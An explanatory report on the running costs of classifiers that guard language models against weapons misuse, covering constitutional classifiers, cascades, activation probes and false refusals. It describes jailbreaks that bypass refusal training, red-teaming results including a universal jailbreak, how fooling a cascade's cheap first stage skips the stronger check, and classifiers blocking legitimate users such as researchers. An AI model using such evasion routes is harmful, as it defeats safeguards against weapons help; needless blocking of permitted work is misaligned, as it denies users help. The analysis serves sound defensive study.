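# The running costs of classifiers that block AI misuse: compute, latency and false refusals

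## How misuse-blocking classifiers work and what they cost

A misuse-blocking classifier is an AI model that scores the inputs and outputs of another AI model, called the guarded model, for one defined kind of misuse, such as help with making a chemical weapon. It can stop the user's exchange with the guarded model when the score is too high. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs such classifiers against requests about weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has built a similar system for biology.

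Most people who use these products have no interest in weapons, but the classifiers run on their questions too. Every ordinary query therefore requires some extra computation, may be delayed, and has a small chance of being blocked by mistake.

### One harmless question

Suppose a student asks Claude how people make soap from fat and lye. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first design, which would apply two classifiers to this exchange.

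The input classifier runs first. It receives the question and any earlier conversation inside a template that describes the misuse to look for. The template ends partway through a verdict on the conversation, and the classifier predicts the next word. The probability it gives to "harmful" is in effect the score. The question about soap should score very low, so the guarded model starts to answer.

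As the model writes the answer, the output classifier estimates at every token (a word or part of one) how likely the whole answer is to turn out harmful, based on the text so far. If a single estimate exceeds a set threshold, the classifier flags the exchange and the answer stops immediately. The soap answer should finish without interruption, and the student never finds out that a classifier was involved.

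A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) changed how exchanges are screened in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their system first checks every exchange with an activation probe, a very small classifier that uses numbers the guarded model already computes as it writes. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a second classifier, which needs more compute and examines the question and answer together. The soap question would probably never get that far. OpenAI's biology filter also has two stages, but as Cunningham and colleagues point out, its first stage sorts by topic, so a school question about cell division would presumably go on to the second stage however innocent it was.

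A classifier produces a true positive when it flags a real request for weapons help and a false positive when it flags the soap question. After a false positive, the student gets a partial answer, no answer or, on some newer models, an answer from a less capable model. Lowering the threshold for flagging catches more attacks but also interrupts more students. Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false positives, then picked the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits.

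Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes false positives as cases where a classifier fires on content outside its scope. The scope for Claude Fable 5, one of the company's most capable models, deliberately includes professional virology and drug development, because the same knowledge can serve a weapons programme. By that definition, blocking a vaccine researcher is not a false positive, though the researcher will think it is. When measuring costs, it is better to count every harmless exchange that the classifier flags as a false positive, even if it falls within the classifier's scope.

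### Why add a classifier to a model that already refuses

Claude learns during training to refuse questions about producing biological or chemical weapons, but jailbreaks can get around this training. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, defines jailbreaks as inputs "designed to bypass" a model's safety guardrails and force harmful responses.

To see how much refusal training achieves alone, Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and ran them against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model blocked 14% of them without classifiers, and adding classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The 86% is a poor guide to how often jailbreaks work in real use, because the set drew on attacks already known to be effective, and Sharma and colleagues had discarded any prompt that failed even on a "helpful-only" model, one trained to answer everything.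 Still, both systems were tested on the same prompts, and the gap between them is large.

A second comparison used prompts that human attackers had written. Sharma and colleagues replayed a random tenth of them against several versions of the system:

| Defence | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None (helpful-only model) | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
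| Refusal training, input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

The starting figure is probably low because attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards. Refusal training removed only about two points. This result is a little unfair to refusal training, because the attackers had been working against a model that already had it, but they had also been working against classifiers.

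Instead of using a classifier, a developer can train the guarded model on the attacks that got through. Sharma and colleagues tried this in early experiments, but the training did not reliably generalize, for example from ordinary text to code. A classifier is also more practical because its developer can retrain it without changing the guarded model.

Anthropic designed its classifiers to block universal jailbreaks, which Sharma and colleagues define as prompting approaches that reliably get past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a field and draw out highly detailed, specific harmful information. They reason that a non-expert cannot check whether an answer is wrong and needs help at many separate steps, so a trick that works once is of limited use.

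They illustrate this with a toy calculation for a process of 50 steps, all of which must succeed. With an unguarded model, a novice has a 95% chance of success at each step. With classifiers, going by the results of their most successful attacker, the novice gets full detail 60% of the time, which keeps the chance at 95%, and partial detail 40% of the time, which lowers it to 50%. The average is 77% per step, which over 50 steps cuts the odds of finishing by about five orders of magnitude, on their estimate. The calculation assumes that steps are independent and that nobody ever recovers from a mistake, so the figure deserves little trust, as they more or less admit. Still, a leaky defence can be worth using if the process is long enough.

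Developers test a defence through red-teaming, in which they pay or invite people to try to break it. In Anthropic's first programme, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, but nobody found one. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week, with eight questions, and one entrant found a universal jailbreak. The classifiers therefore make attacks harder, but a determined attacker may still get through.

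There are two easily confused kinds of refusal. The guarded model can write a refusal itself, because its training taught it to, or a classifier can cut the exchange off. According to *Handle streaming refusals*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, a company that builds on Claude receives the model's own refusal as standard text, whereas a classifier refusal ends the response with the stop reason "refusal" and can name a category, such as cyber. A classifier refusal technically counts as a successful response, so a company that monitors only its error rate will not notice that classifiers are blocking its customers.

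Only the refusals that a classifier adds should be attributed to it. Sharma and colleagues report 0.38% in extra refusals on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, on top of what Claude already refused.

### From moderation filters to written rules

Classifiers were used to screen text before they were used to block AI misuse. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the moderation classifier that OpenAI offered to its customers. It covered sexual and hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment, but had no separate category for weapons. Because only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled included self-harm, the researchers had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, write synthetic examples for the training data.

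In December 2023 Meta released a classifier built for chatbots. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) argued in *Llama Guard* that existing moderation tools made poor guardrails because they did not distinguish user prompts from model responses, each enforced one fixed policy, and customers could not retrain them. Llama Guard was a language model that took its policy as part of its instructions. It also treated classifying prompts and classifying responses as separate tasks, which the researchers believed nobody had done before. Its categories now included weapons, though only 166 of the 13,997 labelled prompts were in that category. Inan and colleagues chose the smallest Llama 2 model partly to keep running costs down.

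Constitutional classifiers, Anthropic's version, differ from others mainly in where their training data comes from. The developer starts with a constitution, a list of written rules about what the classifier should block and what it should allow. In Anthropic's example, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with synthesising Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled class under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The published constitution for chemical weapons has a harmful list, with headings such as acquisition and production, and a much longer harmless list, which includes soap, high-school lab safety and the chemistry of cooking. The harmless list also includes counterfeiting and phishing, which are crimes but fall outside this classifier's purpose of blocking chemical weapons content.

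A helpful-only model uses the rules to write thousands of questions, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model filters out any refusals. Software then translates the examples into other languages, paraphrases them and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognize the subject rather than the wording. The developer adds benign material from outside contractors and trains a language model on all the data.

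For the output classifier, each training text carries one label $y$, harmful or harmless, for the text as a whole. The classifier has to predict that label from every opening stretch of the text. For a text of $T$ tokens, the training minimises

$$\lambda \cdot L_{\text{next token}} + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} L_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

The sum adds up the error at each position, measured by binary cross-entropy (BCE), a standard penalty for confident wrong guesses. The first term preserves the model's ability to predict text, and $\lambda$ sets that term's weight. During training, Sharma and colleagues gradually replace the score at each position with the highest score up to that position. This matches real use, where one high score permanently stops the answer.

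Reducing false positives can also improve security. When Sharma and colleagues added training examples generated from the harmless list to the contractors' benign pool, the classifiers' robustness to attacks improved by over 40%. They think this is probably because a classifier that gives soap questions clearly low scores lets the developer set a stricter threshold without interrupting more students.

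### Costs that recur and costs that do not

Running a classifier on every query uses compute, can add latency and sometimes blocks harmless requests. Developers usually state the compute as overhead, which is the cost of running the classifiers divided by the cost of running the guarded model. For the version that Anthropic first presented as practical, the overhead was 23.7%. Latency is any extra time the user waits, especially before the first word appears. The number of harmless requests blocked leaves out the effort developers make to avoid being blocked. For example, in its help page on the filters for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suggests that developers whose applications do not need biology or chemistry word their requests to avoid those topics where possible.

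Building the classifier is a separate expense, which includes writing the rules, generating the data, training the model and paying people to attack it. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in its first red-teaming programme and promised another $55,000 after the public demo. These expenses don't grow with traffic, so they don't appear in an overhead percentage or a refusal rate.

Building a classifier is not quite a one-off task, because the developer repeats the work whenever it revises the classifier. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It then spent several weeks rewriting the constitution, consulting experts inside and outside the company, producing new training data and retraining. In Anthropic's own testing, the number of biology-related requests that the system diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%. A developer with enough traffic should usually be willing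 to do a few weeks of work for a lasting reduction like this.

Sharma and colleagues consider a safeguard practical to deploy only if it meets certain requirements. Its overhead and latency must be low enough to be cost-effective in production. It must preserve the time to the first token and streaming, the word-by-word display of an answer as the model writes it. It must also keep false positives low enough not to frustrate legitimate users. They gave up some accuracy to meet these requirements, choosing an output classifier that made streaming simpler over a design that performed better in their tests. The prototype that withstood the 3,000 hours of attack would have fallen far short of the definition because it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic.

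The definition contains no numbers, and the standard for "reasonable" has changed over time. In January 2025 Sharma and colleagues presented a 23.7% overhead and 0.38% in extra refusals as compatible with deployment. A year later Cunningham and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first paper, wrote that the same overhead and refusals had "limited the deployment viability" of the earlier system.

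## Compute overhead and how it is calculated

Compute overhead is the cost of checking exchanges with classifiers divided by the cost of answering users on the same traffic. At an overhead of 20%, a developer that spends a dollar on answering users spends another 20 cents on checking the exchanges.

The usual way to estimate it is to count tokens. A language model costs something for each token it reads and more for each token it writes. A classifier mostly reads, because its verdict is a single word or a bare score. Say the input is $N$ tokens long, the answer is $M$ tokens long, and the classifiers between them read every token once. Then

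$$\text{overhead} = \frac{c\,(N+M)}{p_{\text{in}}\,N + p_{\text{out}}\,M}$$

where $c$ is the classifier's price per token read, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the guarded model's prices per token read and written. The input includes the whole conversation so far and any attached documents, because the model needs all of it to write the next reply.

In an example with invented prices, the guarded model costs 3 units per 1,000 tokens read and 15 per 1,000 written, and the classifier costs 0.8 per 1,000 read. A short chat with 1,000 tokens in and 500 out costs 10.5 units to answer and 1.2 to check all 1,500 tokens, so the overhead is 11.4%. If the same model works as an agent on a long task, with files and earlier steps in its input, it might read 20,000 tokens and again write 500. Answering then costs 67.5 units and checking costs 16.4, so the overhead is 24.3%.

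The same classifier's overhead doubles between the two cases because the guarded model's output tokens cost five times as much as its input tokens, while the classifier reads both at the same price. At these prices, the overhead is 5.3% for traffic that is all output and 26.7% for traffic that is all input, and real traffic falls in between.

Some researchers measure overhead in arithmetic operations instead of money, in which case the mix of input and output tokens hardly matters. Cunningham and colleagues use the rule of thumb that a model needs about two operations per parameter for every input or output token. If the classifier and the guarded model process the same tokens, the overhead is the classifier's parameter count divided by the guarded model's. Prices aren't proportional to operation counts, partly because a model can process many input tokens at once but must generate output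 tokens one at a time, which uses the hardware less efficiently.

Operation counts can also be wrong. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026), which compares separate guard models with a detector that reuses the main model's internal states, gives a formula for the computation used by a guard that reads 128 tokens and writes four. The formula counts the two operations per parameter only for the four written tokens. Reading a token takes as much computation as writing one, so the formula probably understates the guard's total by a factor of about 30.

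### Where the 23.7% comes from

The best-documented overhead figure is 23.7%, from Sharma and colleagues. They trained their input and output classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, and used them to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). They sampled 1,000 exchanges at random from Claude.ai traffic, with an average input of 19,322.88 tokens and an average output of 607.22.

To turn tokens into costs, they used the prices that Anthropic charges outside developers. A price list that Anthropic published while it still sold these models is enough to redo the sum:

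| Step | Tokens | Price per million tokens | Cost per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet reads the input | 19,323 | $3.00 | 5.80 cents |
| Sonnet writes the answer | 607 | $15.00 | 0.91 cents |
| Input classifier reads the input | 19,323 | $0.80 | 1.55 cents |
| Output classifier reads the answer | 607 | $0.80 | 0.05 cents |

Answering costs 6.71 cents and checking costs about 1.6 cents, which is an overhead of 23.8%. This is close enough to the published figure that we can be confident Sharma and colleagues calculated it this way.

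The 23.7% figure is an estimate based on list prices, not a measurement of hardware use. List prices include a profit margin. If Anthropic earned a different margin on Haiku than on Sonnet, the true ratio of computing costs would differ from the price ratio, and outsiders can't tell in which direction.

Sharma and colleagues also assumed an efficient implementation, in which the fixed instructions wrapped around each exchange had already been processed and added no compute. They assumed that the output classifier reads each finished answer once, although in use it scores the answer as the model writes it. This simplification probably has little effect on the estimate, because the classifier can keep its intermediate results from one token to the next instead of reprocessing the text.

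The average input of 19,000 tokens is more of a problem, because that is about 14,000 words and few people type that much into a chat window. Presumably a minority of very long conversations and attached documents raises the average. The average is the right figure for estimating Anthropic's total bill, but the overhead on a typical short question is probably much lower, perhaps nearer the 11.4% in the invented chat. The sample also came only from Claude.ai, so it leaves out companies that build their own products on Claude, some of which run agents all day.

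The input classifier accounts for about 97% of the compute used by the classifiers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues chose to work on input classifiers in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* partly because input tokens are the vast majority of the tokens that classifiers process.

### The size of the classifier and of the model it guards

Instead of training a classifier, a developer could instruct a large model to act as one. Sharma and colleagues tested three versions of this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet: one with only instructions, one that also had 32 worked examples, and one that wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. All three used more compute than the trained classifiers.

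Based on their token counts and the same price list, the overhead is about 89% for the version with instructions only. The calculated overhead is the same for the version with 32 examples, because Sharma and colleagues counted the examples as free once the system had stored them. On Anthropic's price list, re-reading stored text costs a tenth of the normal price, so 89% is a little too low for this version. The reasoning version wrote an average of 233 tokens about each input and 250 about each output, which brings its overhead to almost exactly 100%, meaning that checking an exchange costs about as much as answering it.

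Most of the difference between 89% and 23.7% comes from the price of the model used as the classifier, since Sonnet costs 3.75 times as much per token as Haiku. Training contributes indirectly, by making a small model good enough at this one task. Training a Sonnet-sized classifier would save almost nothing. The prototype that withstood the first red-teaming programme used Sonnet-sized classifiers to guard Sonnet, so with the same traffic and prices its overhead would also have been about 89%. Anthropic gave no figure for the prototype and wrote only that it took a lot of computational resources to run.

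Classifiers can be much smaller than Haiku. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared four that used about 25%, 9%, 2% and 0.6% as much computation as the model they guarded. Sharma and colleagues had earlier trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data and found that robustness rose consistently with size. A developer that shrinks its classifier to save money should therefore expect to stop fewer attacks, unless it also changes the design in another way.

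The overhead is also lower when the guarded model is more expensive. Claude Opus 3, then Anthropic's largest model, is priced at $15 and $75 on the same list that has Sonnet at $3 and $15. If the two Haiku classifiers had guarded Opus 3 on the same traffic, they would still have cost 1.6 cents per exchange, but the overhead would have been 4.8%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an overhead of roughly 1% for a later design, but that figure is for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, a larger model than the Sonnet behind the 23.7%. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the change of guarded model.

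### Caching

Prompt caching stores the results of processing a piece of text so that the model does not have to process it again. It matters most in long conversations and agent tasks, where each step repeats nearly everything that came before. When Claude 3.5 was current, cached text cost a tenth of the normal price for both Sonnet and Haiku. The calculation that reproduces the 23.7% figure uses the full price for every conversation token, so it seems to leave out this saving for both models.

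In the invented agent task, suppose that 19,000 of the 20,000 input tokens repeat earlier steps. Leaving aside the surcharge for storing text in the first place, the overhead depends heavily on who gets the discount:

| Price of repeated text | Cost of answering | Cost of checking | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full price for both | 67.5 | 16.4 | 24.3% |
| A tenth for both | 16.2 | 2.7 | 16.8% |
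| A tenth for the guarded model, full price for the classifier | 16.2 | 16.4 | 101% |
| A fortieth for the guarded model, a tenth for the classifier | 11.9 | 2.7 | 22.8% |

A developer that caches text for its main model but not for its classifier would pay as much to run the classifier as to run the main model. The last row is more plausible. Anthropic now charges 2.5% of the normal input price for cached text on Claude Fable 5.2, 5% on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 10% on most of its other models. If a classifier runs on a small model whose caching is less efficient, its overhead can rise from 16.8% to 22.8% because the main model costs less to run while the classifier costs the same.

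A classifier that judges the answer together with the question depends on caching even more, because it checks the conversation repeatedly as the answer grows. If it checked a 500-token answer in ten batches and, without a cache, reread the 20,000 input tokens each time, it would process about 203,000 tokens, for an overhead of 240%. Cunningham and colleagues, whose system checks answers in batches, say that caching makes the approach feasible.

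They also report that this design used about 50% more compute than a pair of separate classifiers, because a Haiku-sized model replaced a smaller one for reading the answers. This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 estimate. On Sharma and colleagues' token counts, reading the answers with a Haiku-sized model adds about 3% to the compute needed to read the inputs, so the increase would be far below 50% even if the smaller model had used no compute. The answers must count for much more in the later figure, perhaps because the inputs were heavily cached.

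### Prices that outsiders can check

Anthropic based all its estimates on its own traffic and prices. Commercial moderation services and open guard models, which anyone can download and run, give some idea of whether those estimates are plausible.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells content filters that customers can put around any language model. In December 2024, it cut the price of these filters by 80%, to $0.15 per 1,000 text units (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%*, 2024). A text unit is up to 1,000 characters. At about four characters per token, the filters cost roughly $0.60 per million tokens, not far below Haiku's $0.80. They would add about 18% to the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the average Claude.ai exchange. AWS charges more in Europe, where it listed a price of about €0.26 per 1,000 text units in July 2026 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock pricing*).

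The agreement with the 23.7% figure is reassuring but weak evidence. AWS's filters screen for general undesirable content, and nobody has tested them against thousands of hours of attacks by people seeking weapons information. A price that can drop by 80% in one announcement is also a poor measure of what the computing costs.

Open guard models can be far cheaper. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b reads a policy written by the customer and reasons about whether a text breaks it before answering. OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, lists it at $0.075 per million tokens read and $0.30 per million written. If it wrote as much reasoning as the prompted Sonnet classifiers did, it would add about 2.4% to the cost of the average Claude.ai exchange, not counting the tokens in the policy. This is a tenth of the cost of the Haiku classifiers. But OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025)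 warns that the model can still take too much time and computation to run on everything a platform handles, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform it.

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) reports the lowest costs, which it calculates for several classifiers from the hourly rent of an AWS machine and the time each request took. A support vector machine, a simple statistical classifier that runs on an ordinary processor, cost $0.17 per million requests. LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, cost $2.77. Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, cost roughly $14, about 80 times as much as the support vector machine.

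At list prices, Anthropic's two classifiers would cost about $16,000 per million exchanges, more than a thousand times the Gemma figure. Much of the gap probably comes from text length, since Claude.ai exchanges average 20,000 tokens and test prompts for guard models are usually short. The rest would come from the larger model, Anthropic's margin, and the assumption that the rented machine is never idle.

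Very cheap classifiers also miss more attacks. The same researchers combined LightGBM with a small language model and measured the pair's F1 score, which falls with both missed attacks and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. The pair scored 0.91 on jailbreaks like those in its training data and between 0.48 and 0.57 on unfamiliar ones. A developer worried about weapons cares mostly about unfamiliar jailbreaks, so I would not treat the $0.17 as the price of equivalent protection.

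Small guards also use much more compute when they write long verdicts. *RealGuard* (2026) reports timings for several open models. Llama Guard 3, with eight billion parameters, wrote about three tokens per verdict and took 29 milliseconds. Roblox Guard wrote about 54 tokens and took 244 milliseconds. The eight-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning, took 792 milliseconds. Time is a fair proxy for running cost on a given machine, but timings from different machines aren't directly comparable. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), guards of seven to nine billion parameters, including Llama Guard 3, took 50 to 90 milliseconds on an older consumer graphics card.

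A guard model's overhead can also seem large or small depending on the defence it is compared with. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compares the overhead of several kinds of defence on ordinary multi-turn conversations. Llama Guard and SmoothLLM, which runs several altered copies of each prompt through the model, had the highest overhead. Latency and energy use rose in proportion to the number of extra tokens a defence generated.

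### Figures that developers give without a method

OpenAI and Anthropic have published compute figures that use different denominators. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that safety reasoning had taken as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. If the total consists only of answering and checking, checking uses 16 units of compute for every 84 used for answering, an overhead of 19%. On the same assumption, the 23.7% overhead from Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic is a 19% share of the total. The two companies' figures are therefore closer than they look, although OpenAI's is a peak. OpenAI often starts a launch with stricter policies and relatively large amounts of compute, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks. It also uses the same tool to check images and video, for which compute can't be estimated from a chat product's token counts.

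Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that classifiers against bioweapons come "close to 5% of total inference costs" in some models. He did not explain how he calculated this figure. Anthropic advertised an overhead of about 1% that same month. Both figures could be right, since a classifier that adds 1% to the cost of running one model would add 5% for a model that costs a fifth as much to run. Amodei may also have been referring to older classifiers.

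No developer appears to publish measurements of the compute its deployed classifiers use, or separate overhead figures for chat, outside developers and agents. Developers also keep the sizes of the models secret. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues write that they cannot report the true costs of their methods "for commercial reasons", and some of the costs in their comparison are illustrative values they chose.

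## Cheaper designs: cascades and activation probes

Anthropic reported that its classifiers added 23.7% to compute in January 2025 and about 1% a year later. Most of the reduction came from no longer running a compute-heavy classifier on exchanges that a very lightweight one had already scored as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues reached this design in three steps, the first of which increased the system's compute use.

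### The exchange classifier

The output classifier in Anthropic's first system never received the question, so attackers could get past it with answers that looked innocent on their own. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges an answer together with the question that produced it. It scores the question before the guarded model starts its answer, then scores the answer in batches of tokens as the model generates them, each time in the context of the whole conversation.

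The existing input classifier, trained from Claude 3.5 Haiku, also worked well on whole exchanges, so Cunningham and colleagues used it unchanged. Classifying whole exchanges increased compute by 50%, but red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities about half as often per attempt.

Cunningham and colleagues counted the compute of the two-classifier system as 100% and measured each later design against it:

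| Design | First stage | Second stage | Traffic escalated | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | none | none | none | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | none | none | none | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | Small internal model | Claude Haiku 4.5 classifier | about 10% | 27.8% |
| Probe-first cascade | Activation probe | Probe and Claude Haiku 4.5 classifier | about 5.5% | 3.5% |

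The percentages in the last column compare classifier systems with each other, so 27.8% does not mean that the cascade adds 27.8% to the cost of running Claude.

### How a cascade saves compute

The cost of a cascade, in which a cheap classifier decides which exchanges an expensive one checks, is

$$C = c_1 + e \cdot c_2$$

where $c_1$ is the cost of running the first stage on all traffic, $c_2$ is what the second stage would cost on all traffic, and $e$ is the escalation rate, the share of traffic that goes on to the second stage.

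The first stage of the two-stage cascade was an internal Anthropic model that used about a third as much compute as the second stage and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If running the second stage on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes 0.333 + 0.1 = 0.433 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

A flag from the first stage only triggers a second check, so the developer can set the first stage's threshold low enough to catch nearly every attack. Flagging 10% of all traffic is tolerable at this stage, though a classifier that refused that much would be useless. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the first stage flagged the vast majority of the attacks in their red-teaming records. They set a much stricter limit for the second stage, which on its own could flag at most 0.1% of WildChat,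 a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

The danger is that an exchange the first stage passes as harmless never reaches the stronger classifier. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that an attacker who can reliably fool the weaker classifier therefore doesn't need to fool the stronger one.

The compute reductions that Cunningham and colleagues report for the two-stage cascade don't quite multiply to the total they report. Escalating 10% of traffic uses 0.433 times the compute of running the second stage on everything, a reduction by a factor of about 2.3. They write that the updated second-stage classifier, which came with a more efficient pipeline, cut compute by a factor of three on its own. Together these should give a factor of 6.9, but the reported total is 5.4, and they do not explain the gap.

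The figures in the table suggest that the factor of three is too high. One cascade uses 0.433 times as much compute as running the new classifier on all traffic, and that amount is 27.8% of the old system's compute. Running the new classifier on all traffic would therefore use about 64% of the old system's compute. The old exchange classifier used 150%, or about 2.3 times as much. The probe-first cascade runs a Haiku 4.5 classifier on 5.5% of traffic and uses 3.5% of the old system's compute, which also implies about 64% for all traffic.

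Under the formula, this kind of cascade can cut compute by at most a factor of three, because the first stage uses a third as much compute as the second even if it never escalates anything. Larger savings required a first stage that uses almost no compute.

### How an activation probe works

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers computes a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for the next layer to use. A linear probe multiplies every activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

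$$z_t = w \cdot a_t + b$$

Here $a_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $w$ is the list of weights, $b$ is a constant and $z_t$ is the score. A score above zero means the exchange is more likely harmful than harmless. Cunningham and colleagues joined the activations from all the model's layers into one list, because probes that used fewer layers let more attacks through.

Scores for single tokens are erratic, and one stray high score could end a harmless answer. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over the latest 16 tokens, which worked better than much shorter or longer windows. After training, they use an exponential moving average instead. It blends each new score into a running average, so the system stores one number rather than the last 16 scores.

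Like the earlier output classifier, the probe learns to score every token from a single label for the whole text, which makes training awkward. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph about laboratory glassware, and only one goes on to ask about nerve agents. An ordinary loss function would push the probe towards predicting a 50% chance of harm throughout that paragraph, because half the examples that begin this way are labelled harmful.

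Cunningham and colleagues fix this by giving each position its own weight in the loss:

$$v_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the smoothed score and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest scores. They set $\tau$ to 1. If an exchange had just three positions, with scores of −3, −2 and 4, the last would receive 99.7% of the weight. The probe can therefore score the glassware paragraph as harmless at almost no penalty, even in the conversation that later turns dangerous. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation, on the other hand, receives nearly all the weight and a heavy penalty. This suits a system in which one high score can stop the answer.

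Both changes helped. Probes with neither the smoothing nor the weighting let through the most attacks, and the combination let through the fewest.

### What a probe costs and how well it detects attacks

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the compute a probe needs using Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. They assume the 27-billion-parameter version has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. A probe needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, so it needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate classifier built on the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

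The assumed dimensions are a little too small. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 has 62 layers with 5,376 activations each, which raises the probe's compute to about 667,000 operations and lowers the ratio to about 12,000. The conclusion is the same. The main model takes around 54 billion operations to generate a token, and the probe adds about a thousandth of one percent to that.

Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe for Claude Sonnet 4 on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. They adjusted every classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. It stopped more than the small internal model from the two-stage cascade and almost as many as the Haiku 4.5 classifier. But it also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers, which is a good reason not to let it refuse anything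 on its own.

A probe also has to be retrained whenever the developer releases a new model, because its weights only work with the activations of the model it was trained on, whereas a separate classifier can stay in place. Retraining takes little compute. Cunningham and colleagues used only about a quarter of their training data, since more did not help, and they could train several versions at once on the same activations.

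### The production system

In the final design, the probe takes the place of the small first-stage model. When it escalates an exchange to the Haiku 4.5 classifier, the system combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55 \cdot z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45 \cdot z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose a student asks about gas attacks in the First World War. The probe gives the question a score of 2, equivalent to an 88% chance of harm, and the classifier gives it −3, or about 5%. The combined score is −0.25, or 44%, so the classifier lowers the result substantially, but the probe's score still affects it.

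Keeping the probe's score in the final decision improves accuracy without adding compute. The probe and the Haiku classifier tend to make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. Cunningham and colleagues found that this pair stopped more attacks than a combination of two separate classifiers, which needs more compute. They chose the best mix for each pair on the test data, which inflates the results a little, but an equal mix did nearly as well for the pair with the probe.

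In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, where it scored exchanges without interfering. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. In their offline tests, the combination had beaten the Haiku classifier alone while using a hundredth of its compute. Escalating 5.5% of traffic reduces compute by only a factor of 18 compared with running that classifier on everything. Presumably they chose a more cautious threshold for real use than their test data required.

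The cost formula also gives the saving from each change between the two-stage cascade and this one. The old first stage accounted for about 21 of the 27.8 percentage points, so replacing it with a probe that uses almost no compute leaves 6.4. Reducing the escalation rate from 10% to 5.5% lowers that to 3.5. This calculation assumes that escalated exchanges are of average length. The actual figure is higher if the probe tends to escalate long conversations, which give it more chances to produce a high score.

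### What the 40-fold and 1% figures mean

Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction in compute relative to their own exchange classifier, which used 150% of the compute of the earlier pair of classifiers it replaced. The new system uses 3.5% of that pair's compute, a reduction of about 29-fold. Dividing the pair's 23.7% overhead by 40 therefore gives too low a figure for the new system. The exchange classifier was still a realistic baseline, because they report refusal rates from its first week in production.

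The newer classifier and its more efficient pipeline account for a factor of about 2.3 in the 40-fold saving. The cascade accounts for the remaining factor of about 18, because it runs that classifier on only 5.5% of traffic. A developer that already had an efficient classifier could expect only the saving from the cascade.

The roughly 1% that Anthropic reports is for traffic to Opus 4.0, not to a Sonnet model. Taking 3.5% of the original 23.7% gives 0.8%, which seems to agree with that figure, but taking 3.5% of the 4.8% calculated for Opus 3 gives less than 0.2%. If Opus 4.0 costs about as much to run as Opus 3 did, the agreement is partly coincidence.

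The two calculations also start from different systems. The system that Cunningham and colleagues use as their 100% baseline had a smaller output classifier than the one behind the 23.7%, and its traffic and use of caching were probably different too. The 1% is therefore best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate. It also comes from a favourable example, because the percentage is probably higher for Sonnet 4.5, the model on which Anthropic tested the system.

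### Retraining the last layer

In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for the best design between a probe and a full separate classifier. They copied the last layer or last few layers of the guarded model and retrained the copies to recognize requests for biological weapons, leaving the model that answers users unchanged. The original model still processes the prompt, and the retrained layers branch off near the end to produce a verdict.

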